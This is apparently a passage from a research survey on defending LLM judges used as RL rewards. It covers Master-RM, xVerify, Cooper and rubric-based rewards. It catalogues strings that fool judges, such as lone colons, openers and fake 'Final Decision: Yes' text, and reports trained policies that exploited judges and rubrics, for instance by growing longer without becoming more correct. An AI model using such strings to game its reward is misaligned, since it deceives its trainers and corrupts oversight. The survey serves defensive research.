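A lone colon or an unfinished opening line is never a correct answer, so a judge can reject all such answers without losing recall. The easiest defences to add change the prompt or use a program to screen answers before the judge sees them. Others retrain the judge, in some cases while the policy trains. Researchers tested most of these defences on fixed lists of strings, which is easier than defending against a policy that can switch to an unlisted string.

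### Removing the question

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, leaving the question out of the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate on master keys from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on the open questions of NaturalReasoning.

A judge also most needs to see the question when it is open-ended. It can usually compare two numbers or formulas without knowing what they answer. With prose, the question determines which part of the reference a response has to contain. Suppose the reference is "The reaction slowed down because sulphur had poisoned the catalyst" and the response is "sulphur poisoning". This is a complete answer if the question is why the reaction slowed down, but not if it is what happened to the reaction's speed. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out the question for mathematics but warn against doing so in general.

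They don't explain why so many empty answers still passed on NaturalReasoning. The references there are often long, so the judge may have mistaken an opener such as "Solution" for the beginning of a similar text. But that doesn't explain why it also accepted a lone full stop on 56.9% of the questions.

Even in mathematics, judges accept some empty answers more often than the average suggests. When the prompt left out the question, Qwen2.5-7B accepted a full stop on only 0.2% of MATH problems, but it accepted "Solution" on 22.2% and "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 16.8%. A policy is more likely to write these openers by chance than a lone full stop. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs with planted patterns, the judge was also Qwen2.5-7B without the question, and the policy still exploited it.

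Zhao and colleagues also didn't measure how the shorter prompt affects verdicts on ordinary responses. A developer who adopts it should measure recall again, especially on answers whose unit or level of detail depends on the question.

### Reasoning and voting

Asking a judge to reason first and taking the majority of several verdicts can make it more accurate when it has no reference. Zhao and colleagues combined the two methods for judges that had a reference, using five samples per response. The table shows the average percentage of master keys accepted across the five test sets.

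| Judge | Single verdict, no reasoning | Reasoning and majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 69.4 |

Three of the four judges improved, but none reached a safe level. The fourth, which had been the most robust, was fooled three times as often as before. The effect also varied by subject. Llama-3-70B accepted fewer master keys on four of the five test sets but more on GSM8K, where its acceptance rate rose from 83.4% to 96.7%.

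Voting can't correct an error that the judge makes most of the time. If a judge has a 30% chance of accepting a colon as the answer to some question, a majority of five independent verdicts has a 16% chance of accepting it. If the judge's chance is 60%, the majority's is 68%. Zhao and colleagues also sampled their five verdicts with little randomness, so the verdicts were probably not independent. Their experiment changed the reasoning and the number of votes together, so it doesn't show which change helped or did harm.

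A panel of different models has a similar problem if the models share a weakness. The rates at which Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B accepted master keys in a single verdict add up to 147.4%, so at least 47.4% of the keys must have received a YES from both judges. A rule that requires a YES from both would still let those keys through.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested such a panel in training, using judges without a reference. Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, judged its own answers, and then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that all had to agree accepted 44% of the wrong answers before this training and 55% after it. Training directly against the panel's verdict didn't solve the problem.

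### Fixing the answer before the comparison

Zhou found that it worked much better to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate answer. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers. When the prompt told it to solve the problem and then check the candidate, it still accepted 71.9%, apparently because the candidate influenced its solution. If the judge's answer is truly independent and has to match the candidate exactly, the judge can accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its FPR can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% in this test. When Zhou used this kind of judge as the training reward, the FPR stayed at zero.

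An equivalence judge already has an independent answer, the reference. But the other text in its prompt can influence how it reads the response. One small judge, given only "{" as the response, filled in the value 0.3 from the reference. The remedy is to extract the final answer from the response before showing the judge the reference. A program can look for a boxed answer, or a separate model call can receive only the response and copy out its final answer, if there is one. That call shouldn't include the question, because the model might then supply the answer itself.

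Asking the judge to extract the final answer before comparing it with the reference is probably not enough if both steps are in a single prompt. Omni-Judge is told to write down the student's final answer first, but its prompt already includes the reference, and it accepted 14.3% of master keys in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Neither they nor Huang and colleagues tested extracting the answer in a separate call.

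### Rejecting empty answers by rule

None of the ten master keys contains a boxed answer, so a program that gives 0 to any response without a box would reject them all. It would also reject correct answers that aren't boxed. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested Math-Verify on responses from Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench. Math-Verify accepted 360 responses, of which 345 were correct, but it rejected 204 of the 549 correct responses, often because it couldn't extract the answer. Such rejections should become rarer during training as the policy learns to box its answers, since unboxed ones get no reward.

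But a policy can also put nonsense where the answer belongs. In the runs that failed for Huang and colleagues, the braces and random characters reached the judge in the field for the extracted answer. The program therefore has to look at the content too. For short answers, the following rules would cover many of the known patterns:

1. Return 0 if the extracted answer is blank. Don't pass the blank to the judge, which may accept it.
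2. Return 0 if the answer contains no letter or digit, unless the reference doesn't either. The exception is for answers such as ∞, ∅ or >.
3. Return 0 if the answer contains text that could only be meant for the judge, such as "Final Decision: Yes", a false system message or a hidden comment in web markup.
4. Return 0 if the answer is many times longer than the reference or repeats the same words over and over.

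A program checks these rules, so there is no model to fool, as there is in the ARE verifier's style check, but the rules have gaps. "The answer is correct. I verified this by checking step by step" passes all four. So does the single word "True", which a program can't ban outright because it is sometimes the right answer. Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern at a time and found that a policy can soon move to another that the judge still accepts. Rules reduce the number of possible exploits, but the judge still has to reject the empty answers that pass them.

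### Master-RM

Zhao and colleagues trained two judges to reject empty answers and called them master reward models, or Master-RMs. The method needs no list of exploits:

1. They started with 160,000 graded examples that Su and colleagues had published. Each has a question, a reference, a response from the untuned Qwen2.5-7B base model, and a YES or NO from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.
2. They drew 20,000 of the questions at random and had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step, one sentence per line.
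3. They kept only the first sentence of each answer. A typical one announces that "we need to find the mode, median, and average" of some donations.
4. They labelled all 20,000 sentences NO and checked that none of them matched one of the ten master keys.
5. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the combined 180,000 examples. This was ordinary supervised training, in which the model learns to predict the label. One pass through the data takes about 1,400 updates.

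The added sentences are fluent and on topic, and most contain no error. Usually the only reason to reject them is that the answer is missing, so the judge learns from them to check for one. Some labels may be wrong, because the first sentence can already answer an easy question. The instruction to work step by step probably keeps such cases rare.

Su and colleagues had trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on only the original 160,000 examples to produce Multi-sub RM, which serves as a baseline for how much the additions contributed. The next table compares Multi-sub RM with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any training as a judge and with the two Master-RMs. The last two rows give accuracy on Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench.

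| | Qwen2.5-7B, no special training | Multi-sub RM (160,000 examples) | Master-RM 7B (180,000 examples) | Master-RM 32B (180,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average FPR on master keys | 12.6% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Worst FPR | 31.0% | 11.5% | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Agreement with people (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy, main set | 89.1% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 95.2% |
| Accuracy, hard set | 80.2% | 82.5% | 84.4% | 86.8% |

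Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, which lowered the average FPR by 11.5 points. Part of this drop may be due to the prompt, because Qwen2.5-7B used a different one from the trained judges. The 20,000 additions lowered the average by one more point, almost entirely on NaturalReasoning. On the other four test sets, Multi-sub RM's FPR already averaged 0.1% or less.

Where the additions mattered, they made a large difference:

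| Response, on NaturalReasoning | Multi-sub RM | Master-RM 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Blank space | 11.5% | 0.1% |
| Colon | 11.0% | 2.9% |
| "Thought process:" | 10.9% | 2.0% |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| "Solution" | 6.0% | 1.0% |

The improvement on blank spaces and colons is the most encouraging, because the added examples were all sentences. The additions had little effect on ordinary verdicts. Accuracy fell by about half a point on the main set and rose by almost two points on the hard set, and kappa hardly changed. The larger Master-RM accepted more master keys than the smaller one, but Zhao and colleagues had no 32-billion-parameter judge without the additions, so it is unclear how much the additions helped at that size.

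These results cover only ten strings, six of which are openers much like the added sentences. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the Master-RMs on lone braces, random characters, false system messages or claims to be correct. They acknowledge that phrases from the end of a solution, where a model reflects on or checks its work, might also fool a judge.

They also didn't train a policy against a Master-RM, although a collapsed training run had prompted their research. The known master keys are unlikely to cause another collapse of that kind. If a policy wrote 256 responses per step and a tenth of them were just a colon, the 2.9% rate would give an exposure of 0.74 false rewards per step. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, no policy exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. But exposure can be calculated only for patterns that somebody has measured.

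### Discriminative judges

Multi-sub RM and the Master-RMs are trained to give a verdict without reasoning, which makes them discriminative judges in the sense used here. There are two ways to build one. The first keeps an ordinary language model and trains it to output only a label, as Su and colleagues did. The second replaces the part of the model that predicts words with one that produces a single number s. The probability that the response is correct is then

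p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

and training minimises −log p for correct responses and −log(1 − p) for wrong ones. Hong and colleagues built their judge, VerifyRM, in this way.

Huang and colleagues say xVerify resists misleading answers because it gives its verdict directly, without reasoning that such answers could influence, and because its training objective is narrow. A generative judge learns to produce whole explanations and may also learn misleading associations with style or framing.

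Their tests on 471 problems fit this account for small judges. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each judge accepted three kinds of misleading text.

| Judge | Writes reasoning | Opening claim to know that the answer is correct | Prewritten verdict | Web markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Yes | 21.7 | 5.3 | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, fine-tuned for judging | Yes | 35.0 | 16.1 | 15.5 |
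| General-Verifier | Yes | 22.1 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| xVerify-3B | No | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| xVerify-0.5B | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-72B did nearly as well although it wrote out its reasoning, and the master-key results already showed that a direct verdict alone doesn't make a judge robust. Training seems to matter as much as the format.

Fine-tuning with reasoning made the small DeepSeek-R1 judge easier to fool, while fine-tuning without reasoning made the Qwen2.5-7B judge much harder to fool. However, the training data also differed. Huang and colleagues trained the DeepSeek-R1 judge on about 20,000 judgments of a strong model's responses. Su and colleagues trained the Qwen judge on 160,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter base model, which probably included more broken or pointless responses for the judge to reject.

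To see whether the resistance holds in training, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepscaleR with xVerify-3B as the second check after Math-Verify. The table compares the reward with GPT-4o's grades, both as percentages averaged over responses.

| Step | Reward | GPT-4o's grade | Difference | Score on AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.26 | 43.15 | 0.11 | 6.9 |
| 250 | 50.83 | 50.47 | 0.36 | 15.2 |
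| 350 | 53.38 | 53.03 | 0.35 | 17.2 |
| 450 | 52.44 | 52.32 | 0.12 | 19.3 |
| 550 | 55.55 | 55.27 | 0.28 | 21.7 |

The difference stayed below 0.4 points (0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1) and didn't grow. The final AIME24 score is slightly above the 20.4 that the policy reached with the untrained DeepSeek-R1 judge. GPT-4o can be fooled too, but it detected the exploits in the runs that failed, so it would probably have caught similar ones here.

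Still, the run can't show that the discriminative design prevented the policy from exploiting the judge. Policies trained with General-Verifier and with the untrained DeepSeek-R1 model didn't exploit their judges either, although both judges reason and accept far more worthless answers. The run also ended only about 100 steps after rewards had diverged with the fine-tuned judge. The run is good evidence that xVerify-3B works as the second check in this kind of training, but weaker evidence for discriminative judges in general. Developers should also check the licence, since Lyu and colleagues note that the smallest xVerify model is for non-commercial use only.

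### Training on the judge's own mistakes

Master-RM's additions target one known weakness. For CompassVerifier, Liu and colleagues first looked for weaknesses to target. Experts checked 5,000 graded responses and recorded the reason for each wrong verdict. A clustering program grouped the reasons into more than 20 types. For each type, the researchers wrote templates that describe the kind of question and the kind of error in the response, then used them to make new training examples. The aims included making the judge less lenient with fluent responses that contain a conceptual error and stopping it from rejecting correct answers over their format.

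A second set of additions targets wrong rejections. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote reference formulas in one to three other forms, and a symbolic algebra program confirmed that they were equivalent. The table shows how each set of additions affected the 7-billion-parameter judge on VerifierBench.

| Training data | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic examples | 84.0% | 79.8% |
| With examples based on errors | 86.4% | 82.0% |
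| With rewritten formulas | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| With both | 87.5% | 83.4% |

These gains are larger than any accuracy gain from the Master-RM additions, but they provide little evidence about empty answers, because the benchmark consists of responses that models gave to real questions. The third label, Invalid, is more relevant, because Liu and colleagues consider the responses it covers especially prone to reward hacking. General models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were much worse at recognising invalid responses than at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and often overlooked repeated or truncated text.

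Liu and colleagues also used CompassVerifier as the reward when training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO. The resulting policies did better on mathematics tests than those trained with Math-Verify or other judges. This shows that the judge is useful in training, but it doesn't rule out that the policies exploited it. On DeepscaleR, even with the judge that failed for Huang and colleagues, the best checkpoint was slightly better than the best one trained with rules alone.

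### Updating the judge while the policy trains

A fixed judge keeps its weaknesses for as long as training lasts. Hong and colleagues therefore update the judge at every step, in a method called Cooper:

1. The policy writes several responses to a question. The judge, which sees the question and the reference, scores each one, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. A rule-based checker picks out the responses it accepts. One of them, chosen at random, becomes the positive example.
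3. Another language model rewrites this response so that it ends in a wrong answer. If the rules still accept the result, the model tries again.
4. The judge trains on the pair, so that it scores the correct response above the altered one.

The loss in the last step is

loss = −log(1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)))

where d is the judge's score for the correct response minus its score for the altered one. If the judge scores them equally, the loss is 0.69. If it puts the correct one two points ahead, the loss is 0.13 and the update is about a quarter as strong. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the judge can't yet tell apart.

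The two responses in a pair are nearly identical except for the final answer, so the judge has to learn to rely on that answer rather than on style. The positive example comes from the current policy, so the judge adapts as the policy's style changes.

Cooper does not train its judge on the policy's empty answers. The judge's training data includes only policy responses that the rules accept, plus negative examples made by rewriting those responses. If the policy writes "{", the rules reject it, so it never becomes a negative example. If the policy writes nothing but "{" for a question, there is no positive example either and Cooper skips the update, so the judge learns least from questions where the policy gives only empty answers. Adding rejected empty responses as negative examples would be a simple extension, since they need no expert to label them.

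The rules are also less reliable in step 3 than in step 2. Math-Verify rejected 37% of correct responses in Hong and colleagues' test, so a rejection doesn't prove that the rewritten answer is wrong. The risk of rejecting a correct answer is smaller here because the other model is trying to produce a wrong one.

Another problem is that Cooper uses the judge's probability as the reward instead of a 1 or 0. Suppose the judge scores seven wrong responses 0.01 and an eighth wrong response 0.02. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single accepted response out of eight would get if rewards were 1 or 0. If the judge had returned 0 for all eight, there would have been no update. Rounding scores below a threshold to 0 would avoid the problem but discard some information about borderline responses.

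Hong and colleagues report that Cooper reduced reward hacking and that its policies outperformed those trained with rules or with a fixed judge. They report that average accuracy rose by 0.54% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A gain this small could be partly due to chance, so the stability of training is better evidence for Cooper than the final score.

Other researchers update judges for agents. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes WebRL, an earlier system that trains its reward model on the policy's own runs so that the judge keeps up with the policy. The survey still lists the robustness of judges under sustained training as an open problem. In VeriCUA, Wang and colleagues fine-tune the judge on a stronger model's verdicts, keeping only those that agree with the checking program. They then train it with reinforcement learning on end states that an agent has just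 produced. Unlike Cooper, this method also trains the judge on the agent's failures, because the program can label every end state. The method only works for tasks that have a checking program.

A judge that changes during training also makes the reward harder to interpret. If the average reward rises from 50% to 60%, the policy may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient. *VeriFine* (2026), which trains models to reason about physical environments, uses one judge to supply the reward and another to measure progress. The reward judge has no reference and changes between rounds. The progress judge stays fixed and compares the policy's reasoning with reasoning that experts have checked. It is a small classifier fine-tuned on about 500,000 pairs of texts. The policy never trains against this classifier, so training does not reward the policy for exploiting it.

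### Which defences have faced a policy in training

| Defence | Tested on fixed responses | Tested in training |
|---|---|---|
| Question left out | Ten master keys | Yes, and a policy still exploited Qwen2.5-7B |
| Reasoning and voting | Ten master keys | No |
| Rule against one pattern | – | Yes, in four runs; the policy exploited a different pattern each time |
| Master-RM | Ten master keys | No |
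| xVerify-3B after rules | 13 patterns | Yes, in one run to step 550, without exploitation |
| CompassVerifier | Benchmark responses | Yes, with better test scores |
| Cooper | Benchmark responses | Yes, with less reward hacking reported |

On this evidence, the best starting point for short answers is a rule-based checker followed by a discriminative judge, with rules to reject blank or meaningless answers. If only a large general-purpose model is accurate enough, a developer can also require a YES from a more robust judge. The pair can't accept more empty answers than the more robust judge would alone, so with the smaller Master-RM the average acceptance rate for master keys would be at most 0.1%. Some recall is lost because both judges must accept a correct response.

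Filling in the untested entries in the table would take little compute. Lyu and colleagues needed about 242 GPU hours for all their experiments because they used a small policy with planted patterns. One of Huang and colleagues' full training runs used 32 GPUs for about three days, or about 2,300 GPU hours. A developer could train a small policy with planted openers and braces against Master-RM using a fraction of the compute that a failed full run would take.

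## Turning the reference into a rubric

Most of the judges described so far give one verdict per response. That works for a number or a name, but a long answer can contain several required facts, each of which can be worded in many ways. For example, one medical training question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. According to the reference, his full deficit is 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but he should receive only about 150 mEq at first because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous.

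Suppose one response recommends 150 without giving a reason, another derives the 780 correctly but recommends all of it, and a third only defines acidosis. A strict judge might reject all three, which would leave GRPO with no training signal from the group. A lenient judge might accept the one that recommends 150, but would still score the correct calculation no higher than the definition.

A rubric replaces the single question with a list of criteria. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of rubrics: holistic rubrics give one overall judgment, analytic rubrics score several qualities, and atomic rubrics consist of yes-or-no statements. Most of the rubrics below are atomic, whereas an equivalence verdict is holistic.

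### From a reference to criteria

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used language models to write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and science questions. They gave the model each question with its reference and told it to write 7 to 20 criteria that a reader could check without expert knowledge. It wrote about 7.5 per question on average. Each criterion belongs to one of four categories. The examples come from the rubric for the bicarbonate question.

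| Category | Meaning | Example | Weight in training | Share of medical criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | A fact or safety check without which the response is invalid | Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 1.0 | 31% |
| Important | Key reasoning or completeness | Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 0.7 | 34% |
| Optional | Extra depth or style | Mentions that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | 22% |
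| Pitfall | A common mistake or omission | Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | 0.9 | 13% |

The reference determines only part of the rubric. For one chemistry question, the whole reference is "Boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene." Only one of the rubric's seven criteria restates this sentence. The model that wrote the rubric took the rest from the question and its own knowledge, so the rubric can contain errors even when the reference is correct. For example, one criterion asks for an explanation of "immulcifiers", a word copied from the question that is presumably a garbled "emulsifiers".

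### Scoring the criteria

The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a program computes

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

If the only criterion is that the response gives the reference answer, the reward is 1 or 0, as with an equivalence judge.

Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively for scoring ("avoids misinformation"), so a response earns the weight by avoiding the mistake. The pitfall in the table above describes the mistake, so a developer would have to reverse its wording before adding its weight. Otherwise, the policy would earn 0.9 for leaving out the risks.

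Gunjal and colleagues also tried a single overall score. The judge sees all the criteria with their categories and rates the response from 1 to 10, and a program rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. Policies trained this way did best overall, and they note that fixed weights can be brittle. But a developer can't tell from an overall score which criteria produced the reward, or guarantee that a missing essential fact will count for more than good style.

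### A worked example

Suppose the question is "Why does bread dough rise slowly in a cold kitchen, and what can a baker do about it?" The reference is "Yeast is less active in the cold, so it makes less of the carbon dioxide that lifts the dough. Allow more time or find a warm place, at about 27 °C. Anything above 55 °C kills the yeast." The policy writes three responses:

- A: "Yeast is less active in the cold, so it makes less of the carbon dioxide that lifts the dough. Let it rise for longer."
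- B: "Dough rises when bubbles of carbon dioxide stretch its gluten, and cold gluten is too stiff to stretch easily. For a light, airy loaf, let the dough rise somewhere warm, ideally at 27 °C."
- C: ":"

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: says that yeast is less active in the cold | 1.0 | Yes | No | No |
| Important: says that carbon dioxide makes dough rise | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
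| Important: recommends more time or a warmer place | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Optional: gives a suitable temperature | 0.3 | No | Yes | No |
| Pitfall: avoids recommending a temperature that kills yeast | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| GRPO advantage in this group of three | | +1.03 | +0.33 | −1.36 |
| Reward if the essential criterion is compulsory | | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
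| GRPO advantage if it is compulsory | | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

Response B never mentions yeast, yet it has a positive advantage under the plain formula, so training would make such responses more likely. If responses that miss the essential criterion get zero reward, B's advantage becomes negative.

The colon earns 0.25 because it recommends no harmful temperature. A response that suggests only a warm place at 60 °C meets one important criterion but scores 0.19. On questions where its attempts often contain mistakes, the policy could learn to write nothing.

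HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, subtracts points for mistakes and gives none for avoiding them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that one untrained model's HealthBench responses scored 0.212 under this system and 0.474 when avoided mistakes earned credit.

Compulsory criteria also have drawbacks. If every response in a group misses the essential fact, they all earn 0 and the policy learns nothing, as happens when a single verdict marks them all wrong. Judging errors also add up. With three compulsory criteria and a judge with 95% recall on each, a fully correct response would lose its entire reward about 14% of the time, assuming independent errors. It makes sense to use few compulsory criteria and limit each to a single fact.

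### Results of training with rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. For the rubric-based rewards in this table, the judge gave one overall score.

| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge's 1–10 rating, with no reference or rubric | 23.9% |
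| Judge's 1–10 rating of the response against the reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from the reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

A rubric written from the reference did 4.2 points better than direct scoring against the same kind of reference, and about as well as the physicians' rubrics. A rubric written without the reference did only 0.3 points better than direct scoring, so most of the benefit came from combining the rubric with the reference. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than direct scoring, but a 0.3-point difference is too small to support that.

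The design of the rubric mattered less. In another set of runs, the full rubric led to a score of 37.2%. Removing the pitfalls left the score unchanged, and removing the category labels raised it to 38.8%. Using only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfalls are hard for a model to write because it has to anticipate the policy's mistakes.

Rubrics helped a weak judge most. When Qwen-7B-Instruct supplied the reward, the policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% with plain ratings that used no reference. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the scores were 27.9% and 25.3%.

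These tests somewhat favour rubrics because HealthBench consists of rubrics. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the grader of the final test, so it may have rewarded the same errors twice. GPQA-Diamond is a more independent test because its science questions are multiple choice. On that test, rubrics beat plain ratings by at most 7% in relative terms, and beat direct scoring against the reference by a small margin.

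### References built from the model's own answers

Many questions have no reference. Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, build one from the policy's own responses:

1. The policy writes eight responses to a question.
2. A frozen copy of the untrained policy merges them into one response, which becomes the reference. It sees the eight responses but not the question.
3. The frozen copy writes at least five yes-or-no criteria based on this reference.
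4. GPT-4o checks every response against every criterion. The reward is the share of criteria met.

They also trained policies with a single verdict from the judge on whether the response was equivalent to the same kind of merged reference. This comes closest to directly testing whether one YES or NO is too coarse. The table gives HealthBench scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with standard errors of about 0.01.

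| Policy | Before training | One YES or NO | Criteria from the merged reference | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Training on the single verdict made Llama much worse than before. Jayalath and colleagues attribute this to the brittleness of coarse judgments. The prompt asked for strict equivalence, which two long pieces of health advice rarely have, so the few acceptances may have depended on accidental similarities. The reference again improved the criteria. When the frozen model wrote them from the question alone, Llama reached only 0.34.

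Merging can produce a better answer than any of the responses that went into it. On mathematics problems, the merged answer differed from the majority answer 5–7% of the time and was right in more than 80% of those cases. On about 1% of problems, the merged answer was right even though all eight responses were wrong. As training continues, the responses become more alike, so merging adds little and the policy stops improving.

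However, a merged reference can contain invented details, and the criteria can then require them. In one example, a physician asks for an admission note for a stroke patient. Qwen3 4B's criteria require the note to say that the patient has had no chest pain, recent falls or recent travel. The physician's message mentions none of these, so the only way to meet those criteria is to make up findings. This would be less likely if a person had checked the reference.

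### When the judge misreads a criterion

A policy can exploit a rubric-based reward because the judge credits criteria that the response doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues measured these two problems separately.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with automatically written rubrics. Within each subject, the runs differed only in the judge, which was either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but they never used the panel's grades as a reward. GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b disagreed on 8% in both subjects.

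The table shows how the medical policies scored on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, which GPT-4.1 graded.

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 while the reward kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the policy had lost 25% of its gain by step 450, although their scores give 19%. With the stronger judge, the HealthBench score improved until about step 350 and then levelled off. Each judge had only one run, but the panel's grades showed the same divergence in both subjects.

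Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at the criteria that the judge newly credited in each 25-step interval. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. The increase was similar for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a more capable policy doesn't solve the problem. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Some of those rejections may have been the panel's mistakes, because gpt-oss-120b matched medical experts' labels about as well as the panel's members did.

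A language model sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types. The examples here adapt them to the bread question.

| What the judge accepts | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a criterion that has several parts | 36.0% | The criterion requires both more time and a warmer place; the response mentions only time |
| Something the response only implies | 34.6% | The criterion requires a statement about yeast; the response says only that warm dough rises faster |
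| A related but different claim | 29.4% | The criterion requires a statement about yeast; the response says that cold stiffens gluten |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. A developer can prevent many errors of the first type by splitting criteria that combine several requirements. For example, one item in the bicarbonate rubric requires the response to use the patient's weight, pH, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate values, and it would be better as four separate criteria.

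### When the rubric leaves something out

A more accurate judge doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. The same panel compared the original medical model with the one trained using gpt-oss-120b. The panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. The next table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

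| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things a response should contain, such as facts, warnings or formatting, and less than 9% was on things it should avoid. It is easier to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could be wrong or long-winded. During training, the responses nearly tripled in length. They met 60% of the criteria that required a safety disclaimer, up from 26%, but slightly fewer of the criteria about things to avoid. The number of incorrect claims rose with the total number of claims.

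The panel's preference without rubrics does not prove that the responses got worse. The panel had no reference for that comparison, and it was instructed to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Mahmoud and colleagues also describe the link between the rubrics' emphasis and the decline as a correlation. Still, all three models lowered their ratings for factual correctness, conciseness and relevance.

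This weakens the other HealthBench results too, because that benchmark also gives about three quarters of its weight to things a response should contain. The trained model's HealthBench score rose by almost half, but when the panel rated answers to the same questions without the rubrics, it scored the trained model slightly lower overall than the original (4.41 against 4.64). The gains that Gunjal and colleagues and Jayalath and colleagues report could hide a similar decline, although Jayalath and colleagues at least penalised responses longer than 750 tokens to discourage earning reward through length.

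### Compulsory criteria and hidden answers

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses errors in judging criteria and good style making up for a missing fact. The researchers trained the multimodal model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on questions about diagrams, charts and other pictures.

Their method checks criteria with a program wherever it can. If a criterion is "states the time shown on the clock", a language model extracts the time from the response, and a program compares it with the correct time. The language model isn't given the correct time or the picture, so it can't use them to fill in a missing answer. For criteria that need an understanding of language, a judge compares the response with a written reference and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge isn't given the picture either.

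A response gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. It also gets none if it is too long, repeats itself or mixes languages. Otherwise, the method spreads out the scores within each group so that small differences count, and the response's reward is the weighted sum of its scores.

Yu and colleagues trained the model that extracts and judges, which raised its accuracy on single criteria from 71.7% to 95.0%. It still made at least one mistake on about 13% of responses. They also tested it on 1,000 deliberately bad responses. Some discussed the problem without giving a final answer, and others were adversarial, for example claiming that a complicated expression simplifies to the desired result. The last three columns give false positive rates.

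| Set-up | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
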